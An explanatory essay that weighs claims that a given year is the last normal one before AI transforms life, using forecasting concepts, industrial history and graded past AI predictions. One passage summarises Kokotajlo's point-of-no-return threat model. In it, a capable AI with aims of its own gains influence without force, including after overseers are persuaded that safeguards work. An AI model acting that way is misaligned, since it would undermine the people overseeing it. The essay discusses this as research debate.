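# Claims that a given year is the last normal one before AI changes everything, and how to assess them

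## What does it mean to call a year the last normal one?

A "last normal year" claim is the statement that a particular year was, or will be, the last before artificial intelligence permanently changes work and daily life. Writers tend to make it around New Year, in newsletters and opinion columns. The year they name is a threshold date, meaning a day or year when, in their view, one state of affairs ends and another begins.

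The title of Steve Little's essay *2026: The Last Normal Year* (2026) states the claim without qualification, but in the text he writes only that 2026 "may be" the last normal year. Little is a genealogist and pastor who writes a newsletter on using AI for family history, and he dated the essay 30 November 2026, four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He defines normal as a time when people could get used to one big change before they had to make room for the next, and when an adult advising a young person on a profession had a fair idea what the work would look like by the time the young person finished school.

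Some of his reasons are stronger than others. The most relevant to his definition is that in February 2026, OpenAI's engineers reported using early versions of a new coding model to find problems in its own training and to help prepare its release. If AI helps its makers finish the next AI sooner, the gaps between big changes shrink, and his definition is about those gaps. He also points to the order of disruption, which reached programmers in 2025 and mathematicians in the summer and autumn of 2026. His working rule is that the easier work is to check, the sooner somebody will try to automate it.

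The argument also relies on a contrast between older and newer systems. In 2024 ChatGPT could miscount the Rs in "strawberry" and repeat the mistake when told to check. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, on how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians signed a paper checking the proof. The contrast proves less than it seems to, because it compares a well-known weakness of an older system with a showpiece of a newer one, and the two can't be measured on a common scale. He expects sixty-five years' worth of advancement, roughly the span from the Wright brothers' first flight to the Moon landing, within ten to twenty years, which would be roughly three to six and a half times the old pace.

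Earlier articles called other years the last normal one. In late 2025, the Substack essay *The Calm Before the Intelligence Revolution* (2025) named 2025, as the last year in which AI mostly helped people with work they were already doing. Shortly afterwards, Kumari (2026), in *Beyond The Chatbot*, a list of predictions for the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, named 2024, as the last time AI felt like a choice rather than an environment.

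2024, 2025 and 2026 have each been called the last normal year. The claims came from three different writers who used "normal" in three different senses, and the piece about 2024 came out after the piece about 2025, so they aren't quite a single prediction postponed a year at a time. All three could in principle be right, each in its own sense, which mostly shows how vague the phrase is.

Gina Chua (2026), in *The year AI upends the natural order*, places the same boundary in the past. Chua runs a centre for the future of journalism at the City University of New York, and wrote the piece for the yearly collection of predictions published by Nieman Lab, a site about the news business. She first calls 2027 the year when the rules change, then corrects herself, saying that they have already changed and 2027 is when people will *see* it. Hacking, for instance, has become so cheap that attackers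 now target even supermarket refrigerators. She compares the moment with the arrival of electricity, when factory owners replaced steam with electric power but left the factory floor much as it was for decades, until they realised that they could power each machine separately. She expects AI to get through that stage much faster, because software and information change faster than buildings.

Some better-known people make a similar claim, but about a "singularity" rather than the last "normal" year. According to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that "2026 is the year of Singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that October. In his newsletter's introduction to the text, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called it "evident" that "we're in the early stages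 of the singularity". Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, presents his account of one week in November as closer to a description of the present than to a forecast. Placing the singularity in the present makes the claim sound safer, but its proponents can no longer say that the evidence has yet to come in, so whether they are right depends on what "singularity" means.

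### The parts of the claim

Any claim of this kind has four components: an event, a date, a degree of confidence, and an assertion that the change is permanent. The four pieces about a "normal" year or a change of rules vary widely in how fully they specify these components.

| | Event | Year named | Confidence | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumari | AI stops feeling like a choice | 2024, as the last normal year | "might", later a flat statement | Stability "might not" return |
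| *The Calm Before the Intelligence Revolution* | AI does almost all knowledge work at or above human level | 2025, as the last normal year | "will likely", later a flat statement | Asserted, with an economic reason |
| Little | Big changes arrive faster than people can get used to them | 2026, as the last normal year | "may be" | Implied by "last" |
| Chua | People notice that the rules have changed | 2027, as the year of noticing | "I think" | Not asserted |

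The vaguest part of the claim is usually the event itself. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, objects that, as far as he knows, neither Elon Musk nor OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has defined the singularity that both announce. He then tries several definitions. One is technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. Another, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is humans merging with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces. A third is a moment past which nobody can see ahead. The oldest, which he takes from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, involves a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Marcus thinks none of these has happened. Readers who disagree can still accept his complaint about definitions, because evidence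 for one is often no evidence for another. For example, Good's machine could exist in a world where nobody has a brain implant.

The word "normal" has the same problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", a thesis they contrast with the forecast "AI 2027". But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. Little means something very close to predictable. The two meanings barely overlap, so showing that AI is a normal technology in their sense wouldn't by itself refute him.

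The date in such a claim is often less precise than it looks. On Little's own evidence, the disruption reached programmers in 2025 and mathematicians in 2026, so their last normal years were 2024 and 2025 respectively. For genealogists, whom he places fairly far down the list, the last normal year may still lie ahead. A single year for everybody has to average over these differences. Choosing a date is not much easier when the events have already happened. In *A calendar for the age of AI*, Toheed (2026) looks, half in jest, for a year from which to number the AI era. His candidates span seventy-two years and include Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine thought, the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. He settles on June 2017, when eight researchers published the design on which later language models rest, but grants that the choice might be arbitrary.

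Nobody in the table gives a probability. "May be" could mean 5% or 60%, so a reader who wants to act on it learns only that the writer isn't certain. Writers also tend to drop their hedges. *The Calm Before the Intelligence Revolution* first says that 2025 "will likely be recorded" as the final normal year, then near the end says "2025 was the last normal year". Kumari goes from "might" to stating flatly that 2024 was the last time life felt predictable. In both cases, the text in between contains mostly more predictions, and no evidence that would justify the added certainty.

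The fourth component, implied by the word "last", is that no normal year will follow. A pandemic year is abnormal, but normal years can come after it. Only *The Calm Before the Intelligence Revolution* offers a mechanism for a permanent change. It argues that until 2026 a company could put off using AI, try it in part, or give it up. From then on, it says, companies that deploy AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps without constant direction) gain so large an advantage that latecomers cannot catch up, which makes deployment "economically irreversible". This argument concerns competition between firms, and it would take further steps to show that normal life ends. Little writes that things would never be the same, but he is referring to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. By his definition, a later year would be normal if progress slowed and the gaps between big changes grew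 long enough for people to get used to them.

### Forecast and mood

Some writing on the theme doesn't name a last normal year and shouldn't be judged as if it did. Jiao (2026), in *Elegy for What’s Left of the Normal*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes "mourning the normal that hasn't ended yet" while finishing university in Chicago, and compares it to mourning a friendship before moving to another country. During a museum visit, an archaeologist jokes that she would like her notebook to be on display in a hundred years. Jiao first thinks it's crazy to expect the profession to exist by then, but that thought gives way to admiration for what the archaeologist knows. Jiao expects the present moment to end "soon" but doesn't say in which year.

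A forecast is a statement that later facts can count against. Nothing that happens in 2027 or 2030 could show that Jiao was wrong to mourn, but that isn't a fault in the essay, which is about what it is like to expect a change. The newsletter writer Alberto has a similar piece, *I Have Been Writing About AI For 6 Years*. He concedes that people in every age have said the world is changing, quoting Don Quixote and Ovid, but insists that the change now takes months and years where it used to take centuries. Many people may feel in the same autumn that an era is ending, and the feeling may have good causes, but it is weak evidence about timing. Little's essay falls between a forecast and an account of a feeling. He subtitles it as reflections on an anniversary, and much of it is memoir, but it names a year in its title and defines normal, which is enough to start asking whether he is right.

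### Terms for grading a forecast

In forecasting, resolution criteria are the written conditions that let anyone decide later whether a forecast came true. Two friends who bet a dinner on a "hot summer" may disagree about who won. They can avoid this by betting on whether the thermometer at the local airport will pass 35 degrees on at least five days before September 1.

*The Calm Before the Intelligence Revolution* comes close to this standard once, when it projects that AI will pass 90% by the end of 2026 on GDPval, a test built from real professional tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten human experts in 70.9% of comparisons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and promised to score them every year. In the first review, *predictions scorecard*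 (Brooks, 2019), he left the original post unedited, including its typos, and put his updates beside the old tables.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, or how often predictions of a given kind have come true. If a builder promises a new kitchen by June and finished five of his last twenty jobs on time, his base rate for finishing on time is 25%. Those twenty jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. The homeowner could instead use all the kitchens fitted in the town that year, and might get 60%. Both calculations would be correct, but they don't show which reference class is the better guide.

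The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence at hand. If the owner's prior is 25% and the cabinets arrive three weeks early, she has reason to raise her estimate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. The weather on any one day is almost no evidence of her calibration. A forecaster who only says that it "may" rain never builds a record that can be checked, because she gives no probabilities.

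One example can illustrate the remaining terms for timing. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives an old boiler a 25% chance of failing in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 40% thinly over later years.

- The modal year, the single year with the highest probability, is 2027.
- The median year, the year by which the chance of failure has reached 50%, is 2029, because the total stands at only 45% when 2028 ends and at 60% a year later.
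- The hazard is the probability of failure in a given year if the boiler has survived until then. For 2028 that is 20 out of the remaining 75, or about 27%, and for 2029 it is 15 out of 55, again about 27%.

The hazard hardly changes from year to year, but the probability of failure in each single year falls because the boiler is less likely to have lasted until then. The householder could sincerely say that 2027 is the most likely year for the boiler to fail while putting the chance of a failure that year at one in four. A year in a headline may likewise be the most likely one but still improbable, and readers can't tell from the headline alone.

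Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, which moved families from farms to factory towns and changed what a working day was. A program that drafts a tenant's letter to the landlord saves an evening, and even a great many such savings would not amount to a change on that scale. *The Calm Before the Intelligence Revolution* predicts a change "way bigger" than the industrial revolution, with daily life unrecognisable by 2035. Little's definition requires much less. It could be met in an economy that otherwise grew at its usual rate, if people could no longer keep up with one new system before the next arrived and were unable to advise their children about careers.

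## What would have to happen for such a claim to be right?

People who claim that a year is the last normal one usually have one of four kinds of event in mind: AI systems reach a stated level of skill, an economic figure such as growth or unemployment leaves its usual range, daily life changes enough for people to notice, or the world passes a point after which nobody can do much about the outcome. These events could be years apart and could happen in a different order.

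### Four kinds of threshold

A capability threshold has the advantage of coming early, because software has to be able to do a job before it can change the employment figures. Researchers can test for the ability on a known date by giving the same tasks to the software and to skilled people. The best-known such threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as the ability to outperform people at a wide variety of tasks.

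Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that reaching AGI would mark a turning point. In their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, because its goal was an explosion, and the consequences were immediate. They expect AGI to have no such immediate consequences, and its arrival to be open to doubt. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement.

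They also find a flaw in each way of defining it. OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, concerns something that matters, but nobody can test it in a laboratory because it describes the state of the world. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which researchers have trouble observing. Anyone can check a test score, but a definition based on scores encourages developers to raise them, which may not make the system more useful.

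I think of these as strong objections to AGI as a date and weaker ones to anything narrower.

There is a clear date when an AI system first beats experts in 90% of comparisons for a given occupation. That date is informative as long as people don't mistake it for the date when the occupation changes.

Economic figures come much later in the process. Statistical agencies publish them on a schedule, and a change in them means that something has happened outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust most other thresholds, call a qualitative change in the GDP growth rate a good proxy for whatever fundamental economic change a person cares about. The industrial revolution brought such a change, while the internet, they say, barely affected GDP.

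Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027", argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that forecasters should not define AI milestones by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast (30% a year instead of 3%) if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano had proposed calling the transition slow if world output doubles within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth is an effect of new AI capabilities and arrives after a delay, because companies first have to design products, build factories and push aside established competitors. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel consumption from global temperatures. He thinks the market value of the leading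 AI projects would be a much better proxy, though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that part of that value rests on promises of AGI.

Both sides agree about the delay, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Economic figures also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as unemployment does in any recession. And AI could have effects as large as the industrial revolution's without producing a startling figure for any single year. Growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% a year, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. It was extraordinary because it continued for decades.

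A change in daily experience is closest to what most people mean by "normal", and people are the best judges of whether they have got used to something. But they will give different answers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect products that can automate most tasks to arrive at vastly different times in different jobs. Social effects are also harder to foresee than technical ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that those about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which Kokotajlo conceded.

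The threshold Kokotajlo cares about is the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he adds that it will probably be a drawn-out period. It could come before any economic boom. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the many workers it would replace, but a single very capable system could be worth a million dollars a day to a political faction. A system with aims of its own might not need an army. It might be enough for the people calling for more safeguards to lose the argument, and plenty of respected people would already be arguing against them.

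Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still following its trend since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he allows that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. So he has shown that the point of no return and faster growth can come at different times, but not which is likely to come first.

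Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change its surroundings. They argue that people decide how much power to give AI, and that companies will have strong business reasons not to deploy it without oversight. They admit that they could be wrong about AI improving itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. The disagreement depends on how carefully people would keep deciding how much power to give AI. In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, someone persuades the people overseeing the AI that the safeguards work, so nobody has to overpower those people.

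The point of no return is also impractical as a test of claims about a particular year, because nobody can tell when it has passed. If somebody says that 2026 was the last year the outcome was still open, 2027 may pass without any event that proves them wrong, and historians might still disagree about it in 2060.

### Little's claim as questions that can be answered

Little defines normal times as those when people can get used to one big change before the next and can advise the young about careers. This definition combines several of these thresholds. The table breaks his claim into four questions, with resolution criteria for each. The first uses GDPval, the test of professional tasks in 44 occupations.

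| Question | The answer is yes if | Earliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do big changes come faster? | During 2027, AI systems equal or beat experts in 90% of comparisons for the first time in at least ten of the 44 occupations | Early 2028 |
| Do people fail to get used to them? | In a survey of the same 5,000 adults each December, most say in 2027 that AI disrupted their work or studies again before they had adjusted to the last disruption | Early 2028 |
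| Has career advice stopped working? | In December 2026 advisers describe twenty occupations as they expect them to be in 2031, and people in those jobs later judge fewer than half of the descriptions broadly right | Early 2032 |
| Is the change permanent? | The survey gives the same result every year from 2027 to 2036 | Early 2037 |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and Little might choose others, but whoever sets them needs to write them down before the results come in. Doing so also makes clear that the claim can fail in two directions, which isn't obvious from the slogan. If most people in the survey already say in December 2026 that they can't keep up, then 2026 wasn't a normal year, and the last normal year came earlier than Little claimed.

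The question about career advice also needs a comparison, so somebody would first have to grade older advice in the same way. Advisers in 2016 may have been bad at describing the jobs of 2021, in which case a poor result in 2031 would be weak evidence about the effect of AI.

The answers could easily be different years. Suppose that AI systems pass the mark in twelve occupations during 2027, but most employers take years to change how they work, so the survey doesn't cross the halfway line until 2031. Suppose also that the advisers turn out to be wrong about programmers and translators but right about nurses, electricians and most of the rest. Then the last normal year was 2026 by the first question and 2030 by the second, and by the third it hasn't happened yet. The order could also be reversed, because a student may give up a translation course over what she expects AI to do, well before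 any system can do the work. The years that forecasters give in surveys also shift with the definition.

### Do large changes arrive in a single year?

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It collected data on 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

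The group found 63 events that each put a trend at least ten years ahead of where its past rate of progress would have taken it. Only ten produced a jump of more than a century from a trend the researchers judged clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Twelve of the 38 trends contained a jump of that kind. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

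Most of the jumps were also in things that matter less than they seem to. A jump of at least ten years appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as its size, but in two of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten largest clear cases. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, some 400 years ahead of the trend, and ran at a loss for years. By contrast, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. Growth in book production sped up after the invention of the printing press, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

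One of Grace's cases shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden change. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one made the crossing, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI might change some jobs in the same way. If an employer can't leave a system unsupervised until its error rate falls below some level, years of steady improvement may have no effect on the job and then change it quickly. This is probably the best argument from this history for an abrupt threshold, though different jobs could reach their thresholds at different times.

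The count is of limited use in judging whether a given year is the last normal one. Progress can become too fast for people to keep up with while staying exactly on trend, and a record can be broken long before most people's lives change.

The electrification of factories shows how long that second delay can be. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Some engineers already foresaw what electricity would do to both. Electricity took about two more decades to supply half of factory power. The share was about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, according to Devine (1983).

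*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains why factory owners took so long to give each machine its own motor, the delay that Chua mentions. The main reason was that it didn't pay to replace plants built around steam or water power while they still worked. The larger gains came with new plants designed for separate motors, which could have a single storey, with machines arranged in the order that materials moved through them. Electricity also had to get cheaper, which it did after 1914, partly because American states changed how they regulated utilities.

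The gains then came quickly. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 that figure was more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. David and Wright call this a "remarkable discontinuity", so electricity doesn't prove that technology always works slowly. But they don't credit electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, and firms had new reasons to use labour better. The surge still took a decade, and it began about 35 years after the first motor. An observer who named 1884 or 1899 as the last normal year would have been right about the technology but decades too early.

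### How late people see a turning point

Economic historians still disagree by centuries about when growth began in England. The traditional date is around 1800, with the industrial revolution. Other scholars have argued for about 1500, after the voyages to the Americas, or for 1270 or earlier. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) puts the start of productivity growth at 1600.

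Their method relies on a simple relation between wages and population. When land is fixed, more workers means less land for each, and wages fall. In logarithms,

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l is the size of the workforce, a is productivity, φ is a constant and α says how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows. The Black Death provides one way to estimate α, because it killed so many people for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. Once α is known, any change in wages that population can't explain must come from productivity. England in 1630 had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, so productivity had not grown in between. During the 17th century wages and population began to rise together, which the equation allows only if a is rising.

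The start date of 1600 stayed the same through the paper's revisions, but the estimated growth rates changed. The 2021 abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted at the time, gave 4% a decade until 1810 and a rapid acceleration after that. A March 2023 draft gave 3% until 1760 and 6% afterwards, and the September 2024 revision gives 2% until 1800 and 5% from 1810. The size of the break around 1810 also depends on the model. It is much larger if the model leaves out the fact that land became less important to production once steam power spread. Because all the data are averages over a decade, no version of the paper could date a change to a single year.

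Modern statistics are far better, but people still recognize turning points late. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions begin and end. It didn't announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. Even though the 2020 recession was unusually abrupt, the committee took four months to date its start and fifteen to date its end. The committee has an established definition and monthly figures to work with. People trying to date the end of normal life have neither, so they will probably have to wait longer.

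### The comparison with February 2020

A sharp boundary between two years is possible, because large changes don't always take decades. The pandemic changed life for most people within weeks, which made 2019 the last normal year before it. Hardly anyone could have known in December 2019 that it would be the last such year, because the pandemic didn't come from a trend that people had been following for years. Much of ordinary life also came back, which the AI claims mostly rule out.

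In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, compared the state of AI to the early days of Covid in an essay that spread very widely, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He asks readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling seemed eccentric. Over "about three weeks", he writes, the whole world changed. He thinks AI is now in the phase when such warnings seem overblown.

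Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer's essay, grant that AI can complete complex and time-consuming tasks at record speed, but call the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, criticizes the analogy between AI and a virus. He argues that a virus doesn't depend on human institutions to spread, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. He also objects that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. Shumer describes telling an AI system what to build, walking away and coming back to finished work. His account is evidence of what AI can do and of how the working day has changed for the head of a software company, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon a hospital or a town council will work that way.

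Pavón's distinction is useful but needs a correction. The virus spread by itself, but it took governments to close schools and employers to send staff home, and they did so within days. Institutions are slow when waiting does them little harm, but they can move fast in an emergency, and an AI emergency might make them do so.

Some effects of AI do spread in weeks. A company can release a new model worldwide on a single day, and students can use it for that evening's homework. Attackers can use it without waiting for an organisation to approve the purchase. Fear also spreads quickly, and a firm can freeze hiring because of what it expects AI to do. But it took decades to reorganise work around electricity and to develop the new buildings, skills and regulations that this required. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, though they may be overestimating the delay for office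 work, much of which needs no new buildings.

According to the US Census Bureau, 18% of American firms reported using AI in November 2025, and 22% did in July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50% in early 2031, although two readings are a weak basis for a projection. Shumer's essay appeared between those two dates. If he meant that AI would spread through the economy as fast as the virus did, the figures are strong evidence against him. They don't settle whether he was right if he only meant that people tend to dismiss a warning until its effects reach them.

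That is still fast compared with the adoption of electricity. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, more than a fifth of firms were using AI, while electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power about 15 years after their first use. But David measured the share of power, while the Census counts firms. A factory with a large steam engine and one electric hoist would have added almost nothing to David's figure, whereas a firm can count as an AI user if one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot.

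## How often have dated predictions of technological upheaval come true?

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would pass for a human with 30% of its questioners in a short typed conversation. Researchers, philosophers and journalists have since predicted dates for machine intelligence, and many of those dates have passed. In graded collections of forecasts about technology in general, the share that came true ranges from less than a tenth to about three quarters, depending on the collection and the grading rules.

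### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), drew on a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group, had collected from literature going back to 1950. The study used the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Some dates were ranges, probabilities or phrases like "within thirty years", so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer to a survey. If a predictor had dated only a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

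The predicted years vary widely. Gaps of fifty years are common, and seven of the predictions fall after 2100. How far ahead the predicted year was varies less. In 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. One explanation is that this is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove him wrong during his current career. Armstrong and Sotala treat the cluster as weak evidence of such a habit. They found much the same pattern in the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and took this as a sign that newer predictions might share the errors of the old ones.

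Those 15 failures are less serious than they sound, because all 15 predictions in the database were wrong for the same reason, which is that human-level AI still did not exist in 2012.

The study's most striking claim, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on what experts had told him could be counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

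Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his new figures. People working specifically on artificial general intelligence placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. The figures suggest that the groups think differently, but they can't show which group is more accurate, and some of the difference may come from people who expect general AI soon choosing to work on it.

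Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict a breakthrough will come just in time for them to live to see it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that colleagues who expected people to copy their minds into computers tended to predict this would happen around their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine called the pattern a law in 2007 and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put the breakthrough within five years of the predictor's expected death.

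That is good evidence against the strict version of the law. A looser version, that people tend to expect the breakthrough at some point before they die, could still be true. Nearly any forty-year-old who made the usual prediction, that human-level AI is 16 to 25 years away, would fit this version.

The writers who called 2024, 2025 or 2026 the last normal year don't fit either pattern. They placed the boundary within about a year of writing, soon enough that they could be embarrassed if they were wrong, although the vagueness of "normal" gives them some of the protection that a distant date would.

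### Well-known predictions and their deadlines

The table gives some of the dated AI predictions that people quote most often, with their outcomes as they stand in late 2026.

| Who | Made in | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1965 | Machines can do "any work a man can do" within twenty years | 1985 | Not met |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, as quoted in *Life* magazine | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years" | 1978 | Not met; Minsky disputed the quotation |
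| Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years"; he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | 2023, with an outer limit of 2030 | First date missed; outer limit still open |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 2002 and 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029; the singularity comes in 2045 | 2029 and 2045 | Open |
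| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network researcher | 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists "within five years", though it might take ten | 2021, or 2026 | Not met for the job as a whole |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI is "probably" smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Not met; in January 2026 Musk gave 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change the output of companies | End of 2025 | Companies began using agents; the effect on output is in dispute |
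| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Not met across the industry |

Several of these predictions were more hedged in the original than in later retellings. People repeat Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists but usually leave out his remark that it might take ten years. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, so no outcome could have proved him wrong. Vinge came closest to a proper forecast because he gave both an earliest and a latest date, but he didn't say how surprised he would be by a date outside that range.

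### False or late

Amodei's prediction is the hardest in the table to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. If he meant code in general, the prediction failed, because AI wasn't writing 90% of it in September 2025. But Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company measured this itself, and its engineers have better access to Claude and more reason to use it than almost anyone else. Even so, a prediction that sounded absurd to many programmers was roughly right for one firm about eight months after its deadline.

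A prediction that comes true late is still good enough for some purposes. A student who believed Amodei and learned to work with coding tools made a good choice whether AI's share of code reached 90% in 2025 or 2027, but a manager who cancelled the autumn's hiring because of his prediction did not. Hinton has since said that he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A medical student who avoided radiology in 2016 because of his advice would have missed ten years of work in a field that still needs people.

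This defence is weaker for a claim about the last normal year than for most predictions, because the year is a large part of the claim. If the big changes Little predicts begin to outrun people in 2034, he will have been wrong about 2026, even though he was right about the change.

There also has to be a limit on how late a prediction can come true, or no prediction could ever fail. Simon's, for example, could still come true. One rule allows an error, in either direction, of 30% of the time the forecaster was looking ahead. Simon was looking twenty years ahead, so the rule allows him six extra years, until 1991. Hinton's five-year forecast is extended to the middle of 2023, and Amodei's six-month forecast by less than two months, to November 2025. All three fail under this rule, though Hinton's ten-year fallback would still have until about 2029.

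*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, describes the same difficulty. If a forecaster thinks an event is likely by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, she gets the same yes-or-no grade as if it had never happened. The paper suggests asking for probabilities at several dates and fitting a curve through them, which gives a probability for every date. A forecaster who had given a 30% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025, and a 75% chance by the end of 2027, would have been marked down only a little for being early. None of the people in the table gave probabilities for several dates.

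### Collections that somebody has graded

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people chose them for being memorable. A fairer method is to grade every forecast in a book or set of documents by the same rule.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities graded each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average was at least "Okay", the second-highest grade. The best included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging scored poorly.

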